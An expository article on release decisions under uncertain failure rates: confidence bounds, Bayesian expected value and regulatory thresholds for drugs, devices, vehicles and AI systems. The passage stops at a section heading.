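# Deciding on a release when the failure rate is known only within orders of magnitude

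## What a failure-rate estimate says and why its interval can be so wide

The developer of a drug, medical device, self-driving car or AI system must decide whether to release it, and in many fields a regulator must agree. The decision depends heavily on how often the product will fail once people use it. When serious failures are rare, tests before release give little evidence about this, and the highest failure rate that fits the results may be a hundred or more times the lowest. People who study such decisions disagree about what to do in that case.

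In an invented example, a product has passed 10,000 tests without a serious failure, and people will use it 10 million times a year if the developer releases it. Each use is worth $1, and each failure costs $20,000. Release therefore does more good than harm only if the product fails less than once in 20,000 uses. This threshold is the break-even rate, where harm equals benefit. At that rate, a year's use would bring $10 million of benefit and 500 failures costing $10 million. Whether the product is safe enough to release depends on what 10,000 tests without a serious failure imply about its failure rate.

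The failure rate is the probability that one use of the product ends in a specified serious failure. Exposure is the number of uses, patients, miles or hours over which failures can occur. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures, provided they use the same unit, such as a rate per mile and an exposure in miles.

The obvious estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, which here is zero. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes this estimate as likely to be optimistic. A product that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all 10,000 tests about nine times out of ten. The paper instead recommends a one-sided upper confidence bound, which is calculated from the test results by a method whose bounds fall below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions,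 such as 5%. A confidence interval also has a lower end, and a 95% interval is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions. In both cases, the percentage describes how often the method works over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular product's rate lies below the bound or within the interval.

### The rule of three

The bound for a clean record takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose every test fails with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

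(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than one in twenty.

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. After 300 such operations, the complication rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula for the bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It lists 29 failure-free trials to bring the bound below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so lowering the bound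 tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

For the product in the example, 10,000 clean tests put the bound at 3 in 10,000, six times the break-even rate of 1 in 20,000. The developer would need about 60,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to the break-even rate. *R-BED* says that "a bound is not a measurement", and the true rate could be a thousandth of the bound. The table gives the consequences of several possible rates and the chance that a product with each rate would pass all 10,000 tests.

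| True failure rate | Expected failures in a year | Net result of a year's use | Chance that 10,000 tests all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | gain of $9.8 million | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | gain of $8 million | 90% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | zero | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | loss of $10 million | 37% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | loss of $50 million | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | loss of $190 million | under 0.01% |

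The tests all but exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They do much less to show which side of break-even the rate falls on, and the decision depends on that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports the same 37% for red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. A model that misbehaves on average once in 10,000 prompts has that chance of getting through 10,000 prompts without misbehaving.

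### One failure and a 220-fold interval

Now suppose that one of the 10,000 tests had failed. The estimate becomes 1 in 10,000. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about minus 1 in 10,000, which is impossible for a failure rate, to plus 3 in 10,000. The formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when there are so few failures.

The standard remedy dates from 1934, when Clopper and Pearson introduced what *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes as by far the most widely used exact interval. It works directly with the probabilities of each possible number of failures and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The lower end is the rate L at which one or more failures would have had a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate U at which one failure or none would have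 had that probability:

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025

(1 − U)ⁿ + nU(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.025

With n = 10,000, L is about 2.5 in a million and U is about 560 in a million, or about 220 times L.

Part of that span comes from the method used to calculate the interval. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains that "exact" refers to the probabilities in the equations and that the interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, often more, so it tends to be wider than necessary. But most of the width comes from having seen only one failure. Ten failures in 100,000 tests would give the same estimate of 1 in 10,000 with an interval whose ends differ by a factor of about 3.8. With 100 failures in a million tests, the factor would be 1.5. In proportional terms, precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed, so a safe product's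 failure rate is hard to estimate precisely because testing produces few failures.

The absolute uncertainty in the number of failures grows with use. Over another 10,000 uses, the two ends of the interval correspond to 0.025 and 5.6 expected failures, a difference many developers could accept. Over 10 million uses a year, they correspond to about 25 and 5,570 expected failures. At the low end, failures would cost about $0.5 million and leave a net gain of $9.5 million, while at the high end they would cost $111 million and result in a net loss of about $101 million.

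### Adding what was known before the tests

Confidence bounds use only the test results, but developers usually know more, such as how similar products have performed or how carefully the engineers checked the design. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge through a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that does not yet reflect the test results. Updating the prior on the results gives a new distribution, the posterior. The developer needs a prior to give a probability that the failure rate lies below some value.

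*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After f failures in n tests, the posterior is a beta distribution with a mean of (f + 1)/(n + 2). For 10,000 tests without a failure, the mean is 1 in 10,002, about twice the break-even rate. The Jeffreys prior, another conventional choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its posterior mean is (f + ½)/(n + 1), which gives 1 in 20,002, almost exactly the break-even rate. Neither prior contains any knowledge of the product, but the choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of two, which can change the release decision when the estimate is this close to break-even.

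A Bayesian analysis doesn't remove the width either. With one failure in 10,000 tests, the central 95% of the posterior under the Jeffreys prior still covers a 43-fold range. Real prior knowledge could narrow that range, if someone can defend the numbers. Bishop and colleagues regard justifying the prior as a major difficulty, because assessors who pick one for its mathematical convenience may reason correctly from a premise they can't support.

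### What the computed interval leaves out

All these calculations deal with sampling error, which comes from chance in which uses were tested. More tests reduce this error but do not, by themselves, reduce the other sources of doubt, which the computed interval leaves out.

The tests may not resemble real use. Suppose that 2% of the product's uses are of a kind the developer never tested, and that one in 200 of these fails. These failures alone make the overall rate 1 in 10,000. The developer could run a million more tests that leave out these uses, see no failures, and report an upper bound of 3 in a million, about a thirtieth of the true rate. More generally, Kaur states that without some assumption linking test conditions to conditions of use, a clean test result sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

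A large but poorly designed sample can give a narrow interval around an inaccurate estimate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with the official count. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had narrower confidence intervals but an average error of 37%. The smaller had 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%, because its sample was better designed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem at OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they forecast one kind of misbehaviour at 1.7 per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, mainly because the test set-up differed from the live product.

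Tests may also be too similar. AI testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, it divides the number of tests by 3.4. By this rough estimate, 10,000 tests without a failure count as only about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

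When failures are too rare or too costly to count, engineers estimate the rate from a model or from judgement, and the model may be wrong. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Sampling theory doesn't account for a thousandfold spread among people assessing the same machine. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. NASA's engineers put the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

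The flight record later settled part of the dispute. By 2004 NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, a figure one of its managers gives in the Space.com article *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate based on that record runs from about 1 in 470 to 1 in 16. That interval includes the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, but the managers' estimate is far outside it.

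*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why very small calculated probabilities deserve particular suspicion. A calculation gives the probability of failure assuming that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an analysis puts the rate at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the rate would be 1 in 1,000. The overall probability of failure is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Checking the analysis for mistakes might therefore change the overall probability, while refining the calculation would barely affect it.

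Finally, the product or its use may change after the tests. Bishop and colleagues note that their formulas hold only while the system and the way people use it stay the same. That is plausible for a self-moving crane in a factory, but much less so for a consumer car that receives frequent software upgrades. Even without upgrades, test drives in summer are a poor guide to how the car will perform in winter. A failure rate also covers only the failures that somebody specified. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study a separate quantity, the chance that the next use brings a kind of failure that no test has yet shown.

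### Five views of the decision

The developer in the example thus has a clean record, an upper bound six times the break-even rate, and further doubts that the bound does not cover. There are five main views on how to decide in that position. The first is to release the product only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is low enough. The second is to release it if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, with both averaged over the posterior. The third is to limit the worst possible loss, or the largest regret, which is the difference between the best result possible with full knowledge and the result of the choice made. The fourth is to keep testing as long as the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after seeing more evidence instead of now, exceeds the cost of the tests and the delay. The fifth is to release in stages, starting with a limited number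 of users or uses and widening the release only if the results are good enough.

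## Release only when the upper confidence bound is low enough

The first view allows release only after a test is passed against a limit fixed in advance. Armed forces have long tested equipment this way. According to the UK's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, the main purpose of a reliability demonstration test is to decide whether a system is good enough, and estimating its reliability is secondary. Regulators have also required the upper confidence bound to fall below a set limit for diabetes drugs, vaccines and heart valves.

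### How the rule works

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the tolerable failure rate. It must be above zero, because no number of clean tests brings the bound down to zero. In the example, the obvious limit is the break-even rate of 1 in 20,000.
2. Choose the confidence level, usually 95%.
3. Work out how many tests to run and how many failures to allow.
4. Run the tests, compute the upper bound and release the product only if the bound lies below the limit.

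ASTM, a standards organisation, has a shorthand for the first two steps. R99C90 means that a test must demonstrate 99% reliability with 90% confidence.

If the plan allows no failures, the number of tests follows from the equation behind the rule of three. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the limit p is 1 in 20,000, the rule requires n = 59,914 clean tests, so the example product fails with its 10,000. Lower limits require many more tests. Kaur gives 299,572 clean tests for a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the same arithmetic requires enormous test mileages for driverless cars.

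A product with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, one-fifth of the break-even rate, has only a 55% chance of getting through 60,000 tests without a failure. The developer can improve those odds by running more tests and allowing a few failures. The table compares the zero-failure plan with one that allows up to four failures in about 183,000 tests.

| True failure rate | Net result of a year's use | Chance of passing: no failures in 60,000 tests | Chance of passing: up to four failures in 183,000 tests |
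|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | gain of $9.8 million | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | gain of $8 million | 55% | 96% |
| 1 in 40,000 | gain of $5 million | 22% | 52% |
| 1 in 20,000 | zero | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | loss of $10 million | 0.25% | under 0.01% |

Both plans give a product at the limit a 5% chance of passing. The longer plan is much more likely to pass a good product, but it takes three times as many tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing AI control policies, gives a smaller example of how the number of tests needed grows with each failure. Demonstrating a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

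The developer has to choose the plan before seeing the results. Suppose it plans to run 60,000 tests and release only if none fail, but it sees one failure and continues to 95,000 tests, the number required by a plan that allows one failure. Either plan alone gives a product whose failure rate is exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. Switching to the longer plan after a failure raises that chance to nearly 8%, and a further extension after a second failure raises it above 9%.

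Li and colleagues avoid this problem for their bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure. Their method lets a developer check the bound after every test and release the system as soon as the bound falls below the threshold. It works like a series of bets that the chance is below the threshold. Each test without a new kind of failure adds to the gambler's capital, and each new kind reduces it. At 95% confidence, testing stops once the capital reaches 20 times the starting amount. In trials on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%.

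### The case for the rule

When a failure rate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, two experts can hold very different priors and neither can prove the other wrong. The upper confidence bound doesn't depend on a prior, so both experts compute the same figure from the same tests. Under this rule, a product whose true failure rate is at or above the limit also has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the prior, as long as the tests are independent and resemble real use.

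This cap applies to each bad product separately and doesn't limit the share of approved products that are bad. Suppose developers submit 1,000 products: 900 with failure rates just above break-even and 100 with rates of 1 in 100,000. Under the 60,000-test plan, about 45 of the 900 pass, along with about 55 of the 100. Nearly half of the approved products would do slightly more harm than good. To predict that share, a regulator would need a prior, in this case an estimate of how many submitted products are bad.

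A limit and a confidence level are also easy to write into a contract or regulation. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% probability of completing an 18-hour mission without failure. The buyer and developer can agree in advance what counts as a pass, and an outsider can check the calculation afterwards.

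The same calculation can show how little evidence an informal rule requires. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers letting an AI agent act unattended once a human has approved ten of its actions without finding a fault. After ten faultless actions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 25.9%. That bound also applies to actions under human review, but the operator needs to know the failure rate without review. Even a much lower bound can permit many failures if the agent takes many actions. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

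Perhaps the most important argument is about the burden of proof, which the rule puts on whoever wants to release the product. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, note that under US law a company had to prove a drug safe before selling it, while the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove a chemical harmful to keep it off the market.

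In the example, the 10,000 clean tests don't settle which side of break-even the failure rate is on, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The product stays off the market if the developer must prove safety, but goes on sale if the regulator must prove harm. The burden of proof also affects how much developers test. A developer who must prove safety has a reason to run tests, because without any the upper bound is 100%. If the regulator must prove harm, a developer may do better by not testing.

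Many defenders also think it worse to approve a bad product than to refuse a good one. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which one member of a committee on EPA risk assessment wrote on behalf of several, compares this to catching a plane. A traveller who doesn't know how long the queue will be allows for a long one, because arriving ten minutes late is worse than arriving ten minutes early. The author believes the public likewise considers unnecessary deaths worse than unnecessary spending. This supports some margin of safety, but how much depends on the harm done by waiting, which is small at an airport but may include deaths when the product would save lives.

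### The bandit method of the same name

In machine learning, "upper confidence bound" usually refers to a method with nearly the opposite effect. It is used in bandit problems, where someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The method computes an upper bound on each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest bound. Rarely tried options have wide intervals and therefore high bounds, so the method tends to pick them.

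The release rule uses the upper confidence bound on harm, so a wide interval counts against the product. In the example, failure rates from zero to 3 in 10,000 are consistent with the clean record, and a year's use could bring anything from a gain of $10 million to a loss of $50 million. A decision-maker following the bandit method would release the product for the possible gain, but the release rule would not allow it because the possible loss is too large.

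An option with an unknown success rate can be better than a known one if you can switch after it fails. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) compares two treatments for a patient who needs treatment in two periods. One is known to work half the time, and the other has an unknown success rate, with every value equally likely. A patient who starts with the unknown treatment and switches if it fails can expect about 1.08 healthy periods, against 1 with the known treatment. That patient risks only one bad period before switching, whereas a developer who releases to everyone at once may learn of a high failure rate only after thousands of failures.

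### Arbitrary levels and missing benefits

Critics object that nothing about the product makes 95% the right level of confidence. ASTM lists 99%, 95%, 90% and 63.2% as common choices, which in the example would require about 92,000, 60,000, 46,000 and 20,000 tests without a failure. Military testers also use a "three times rule", which STAT COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics, describes as still popular. The test runs for three times the required average time between failures and allows one failure, which gives 80% confidence. In the example, a product with one failure in 60,000 tests would pass under this rule but not at 95% confidence.

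Kaur replies that a regulator can derive the standard of evidence from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe AI model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The regulator should then require a clean record that is 100 times less probable for an unsafe model than for a safe one. If an unsafe model produces harmful output once in 10,000 prompts and a safe one half as often, this takes 92,097 clean tests. The derivation justifies the standard, but it requires a prior probability that the model is unsafe, so anyone who adopts the rule to avoid priors must choose the confidence level by convention. Fixing the level in advance still stops people from choosing one to suit the results, and a strict level may deter developers of bad products from applying.

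The rule accounts for benefits only through the limit. If each use in the example were worth $10 instead of $1, the break-even rate would be 1 in 2,000, and the 10,000 clean tests would be more than enough. But once the limit is set, the loss from refusing a good product doesn't affect the decision. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the product would bring a net gain of $8 million a year, but it would have a 45% chance of failing the 60,000-test plan. The expected loss from wrongly refusing it is therefore $3.6 million for every year it stays off the market. The severity of failures also affects the decision only through the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for severity, and that sampling can't bound the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

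Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe the treatment of Zeckhauser's wife, who had stage-3 breast cancer. Her doctors were reluctant to attempt a bone marrow transplant because the procedure killed 4% of patients. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. The estimated net gain of about 6 points supports the decision, though her recovery doesn't prove it right. A 1% limit on treatment deaths would have ruled out the transplant.

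Refusing a product can also leave people exposed to something worse. Huber warned in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that regulation could block changes that reduce risk, because new products have to prove their safety while existing ones stay in use. Sunstein (2003) criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. These versions put the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk, and he calls them "literally paralyzing" because inaction creates risks too. The upper-bound rule avoids this paralysis by making refusal the default, but refusal still carries risk. If the product in the example would replace one that fails once in 5,000 uses, keeping the old product for another year means 2,000 expected failures. A limit based on the old product's failure rate would account for this, but 10,000 clean tests aren't quite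 enough to meet that limit either.

### Stacked upper bounds

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), raise a further objection about estimates built from several uncertain factors. Regulators estimate a chemical's cancer risk by multiplying figures for emissions, exposure and the risk per unit of exposure. If an assessor uses a cautious value for each, the errors multiply too. Five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, give 32 times the expected risk. For a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts considered two values for each of three factors and got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. An assessor following standard EPA procedure would have chosen the cautious value for all three factors.

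Stacking can also reverse the ranking of two risks. In another of their examples, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who restricts B may push people towards A.

Viscusi and Hamilton describe how cautious assumptions compounded in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA analysts estimated the risk from contaminated groundwater by assuming that an adult drank two litres a day, roughly the 90th percentile, for 30 years, roughly the 95th. The averages were 1.4 litres and nine years, so these two assumptions alone raised the estimate almost fivefold. The analysts also used high values for the chemical's concentration and its power to cause cancer. In *Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments*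 (1997), Viscusi and colleagues found that, across 141 sites, the EPA's cautious values gave risks 27 times those from average values. Hamilton and Viscusi reported in 1999 that combining several 95th-percentile inputs produced an estimate beyond the 99th percentile of the actual risk distribution.

Suppose the factors are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Multiplying their 95th percentiles then gives a value above the 95th percentile of their product. On the log scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the sum for k factors is 1.645k of those standard deviations above the total's mean. The total's own standard deviation is only √k times as large as each factor's, so the result is 1.645√k of the total's standard deviations above the mean. This is the 99th percentile for two factors and the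 99.8th for three.

The National Academies author replies that a high percentile isn't always far above the average. When a quantity is very uncertain and can't be negative, a few very large possible values pull the average up. If the uncertainty is a factor of 10 in either direction, the average is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. At a factor of 25, the average nearly equals the 95th percentile, so stacking 95th percentiles would hardly overstate the average risk. The uncertainty may well be that large for a chemical's power to cause cancer at low doses, where competing models can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, but it is smaller for how much water people drink or how long they live in one place. The 27-fold gap at the Superfund sites shows that the estimates there were far above the average.

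In the example, the developer tests the whole product and computes a single bound, so nothing compounds. Compounding becomes a problem when a developer multiplies separate bounds, such as one for how often an AI system misbehaves and another for how often a monitor misses it. If tests have measured both rates, a statistician can compute one 95% bound for the two rates multiplied together. If some factors rest on judgement, the assessor can use the Monte Carlo method that Viscusi and Hamilton describe, which draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to find the 95th percentile of the results. But this method requires a probability distribution for every factor, and the distribution for an unmeasured factor is a prior.

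## Release when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm

The second view accepts the prior that the first tries to avoid, and allows release if the average outcome over the posterior is a net gain. Withholding a good product counts as a loss in this calculation, just as releasing a bad one does.

### Why only the mean counts

Suppose people will use the product N times, each use is worth v, and each failure costs c. If the true failure rate is p, the net result is N(v − cp). Averaging this over the posterior gives

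expected net result = N(v − c × mean of p)

so release pays when the posterior mean is below v/c, which is the break-even rate. The width of the distribution doesn't appear in the formula. This holds under two conditions: total harm must grow in proportion to the number of failures, and the decision-maker must choose once, with no chance to act on later results.

Howard (1988) argues in *Uncertainty about Probability* that logical consistency requires using the mean of an uncertain probability, not the median as some had suggested. Viscusi and Zeckhauser agree that doubt about a probability shouldn't matter in a single-period choice, although it can be an advantage when people can learn and switch. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* warns that, for the same reason, describing such doubt often has no value of information.

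In the running example, suppose the developer starts by giving equal weight to four failure rates. To update the weights, it multiplies each by the chance that a product with that rate passes all 10,000 tests, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Failure rate | Probability before the tests | Chance that 10,000 tests all pass | Probability after the tests | Contribution to the mean, per 100,000 uses |
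|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 25% | 99% | 44% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 90% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 37% | 16% | 1.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% | under 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.002 |

Before the tests, the mean failure rate was about 28 in 100,000, more than five times the break-even rate, and the developer should have held the product back. The clean record lowers the mean to about 2.1 in 100,000. At that rate, the developer can expect 207 failures in a year's use, costing $4.1 million against $10 million of benefit. The developer should therefore release the product, for an expected gain of about $5.9 million a year, despite a 16% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000, which would mean a $10 million loss for the year.

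The uniform prior leads to the opposite decision, because its posterior mean of about 1 in 10,000 gives release an expected loss of $10 million.

### How a wide interval raises the mean

A wide interval can still change the decision, because a few very high possible values raise the mean, as they do in estimates of chemical risk. If the failure rate follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, the mean is larger than the median by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

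A 95% interval covers 3.92σ on the log scale. If its ends differ by four orders of magnitude, then 3.92σ = ln(10,000) = 9.21 and σ is 2.35. The mean is therefore about 16 times the median. The ratio is 2 for an interval of two orders of magnitude and about 500 for six.

If the median failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the interval spans four orders of magnitude, the mean is 16 in 100,000, three times the break-even rate. The expected loss from a year's use would be about $22 million, even though there is a 75% chance that release would do more good than harm. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the top 2.5% of the distribution, where the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000.

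Clean tests are strong evidence against rates that high. If this lognormal distribution described the developer's beliefs before the 10,000 clean tests, the results would cut the mean to about a tenth of its earlier value, or 1.6 in 100,000, but would only halve the median. Release would then have an expected gain of $6.8 million.

### When one failure is a catastrophe

The simple rule assumes that the tenth failure does as much harm as the first. That is wrong if, for example, a single failure would destroy a whole site and leave nothing for later failures to damage. The decision then depends on the chance of at least one failure.

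Take 100,000 uses under the four-rate posterior. If the failure rate were known to be 2.1 in 100,000, the chance of no failure would be 13%. Averaging over the four possible rates gives 54%:

0.44 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.37 + 0.16 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.54

Both calculations give about two expected failures, but when the rate is unknown, most of those expected failures come from the cases where the rate is high. At 1 in 10,000 the product would fail about ten times, and at 1 in a million it would probably not fail at all. Howard shows that the probability of a given number of events in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution (the averages of p, p², p³ and so on), so the mean alone doesn't determine it. Here the uncertainty makes release look better than it would from the mean alone.

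A society that especially fears large total losses has the opposite concern. At a known rate of 2.1 in 100,000, 10 million uses would nearly always produce between 180 and 235 failures. Under the posterior, the total is likely to be around 10, 100 or 1,000. Adding users averages out chance variation but not uncertainty about the failure rate, because all users share the same unknown rate.

Suppose 1,000 failures in one year would overwhelm hospitals or bankrupt insurers, so that each failure did more harm than usual. The expected gain from release would disappear once each failure in such a year cost about 2.8 times the normal $20,000. The decision-maker can still average over the posterior, but only by using a cost per failure that rises with the total number of failures.

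Because the rate is shared, one failure also changes the estimated probability of another. In Howard's numerical example, one failure in a group of nuclear plants thought to be very safe significantly raises the probability of a second. If the product in the running example failed on its first use after the tests, the posterior mean would roughly quadruple to 8 in 100,000, which is above break-even.

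### Replacing the fixed significance level

In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) calls the rules of statistical inference arbitrary and "entirely irrelevant" to the choice between health care treatments, which should depend only on mean net benefit. The spread of the distribution matters only for deciding whether to gather more information. Waiting for statistical significance wastes money or harms health, because patients go without a treatment that is better on current evidence.

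Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares treatments in a similar way. According to *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial*, when it uses an economic model, adoption depends on whether the new treatment has the larger net benefit, not on whether its effect is statistically significant. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical prediction models, estimates that requiring a statistically significant net benefit could take samples in the millions. It gives the analogy of a statistician choosing between two bus routes, who should take the one that looks better on the data so far and might collect more bus times for the next trip.

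The same reasoning can produce a significance level for each disease. In a drug trial, this level is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally sets it at 2.5%. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the level and trial size that would minimise expected harm to patients. Their model has these parts:

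- The drug either has one fixed positive effect or has no effect and causes side effects, with a 50% prior probability of each.
- Approving an ineffective drug costs 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death is 1. They took this figure from US data on the harm done by medical treatment.
- Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability.
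- A larger trial exposes more people to a drug that may be harmful, and delays an effective one for everybody.

| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients in each arm of the trial | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
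| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives optimal significance thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. If the model is right, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

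A level near 28% follows from the relative harms of approving a drug that doesn't work and rejecting one that does. Expected harm is lowest if the regulator approves a drug whenever the probability that it works exceeds the harm of wrong approval divided by the sum of the two harms. This threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer and about 58% for prostate cancer.

The exact levels are less certain than the ranking of diseases. The model uses the same side-effect cost for every drug, though a new cancer drug may be much more toxic than average. Its results also depend heavily on the prior probability that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this probability from 50% to 60% for a pancreatic cancer drug moves the best level from 27.9% to 51.2%. The prior might change if the regulator adopted such a level, because companies would have more reason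 to submit weak drugs.

### Harms caused and harms left unprevented

So far a death caused by the product has counted the same as a death it could have prevented. Many people and regulators consider the first worse. Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the difference as a weight, w. If a patient would survive with probability s without a drug, and the drug adds i through its benefits and takes away r through its side effects, the value of taking it is

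s + i − wr

With w = 1, the patient simply maximises the chance of survival. With w = 1.5, a drug that kills 10% of patients must save at least 15% to be worth taking. In the running example, weighting the cost of failures by 1.5 reduces the expected gain from $5.9 million to $3.8 million, and release stops being worthwhile at a weight of about 2.4.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour w = 1. They argue that patients who think it over should want the best chance of staying alive, whatever might kill them. They say the FDA gives more weight to the harms that drugs cause partly because it wants to avoid blame. When side effects kill a patient, the death can be traced to the drug, but usually nobody can identify the patients a rejected drug would have saved.

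Their argument is strongest when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, as a cancer patient does. It is weaker for a driverless car that kills a pedestrian who never chose to ride in it. Fewer total deaths don't compensate that pedestrian, and a regulator might reasonably give extra weight to harm imposed on people who neither agreed to the risk nor gained from it. That reason for extra weight doesn't apply to a drug that informed patients want. In October 1988, AIDS activists held a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA" to demand faster access to drugs, and two weeks later the agency announced an expedited process for HIV drugs.

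Even with w = 1, somebody has to compare different kinds of harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a medical panel's figures for two drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer. Among 1,000 women over five years, the drugs would prevent seven to nine invasive breast cancers but cause four to seven cases of blood clots and four uterine cancers. Whether the benefit exceeds the harm depends on how bad each outcome is and on each woman's own risk. Counting cases alone could make the drugs look harmful.

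A decision-maker who wants extra caution should apply it once, through w. Also replacing the mean failure rate with an upper bound adds a second margin, whose size depends on how uncertain the rate is. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that using such bounds sacrifices more benefits as the distributions become wider.

### The FDA's draft guidance on thresholds

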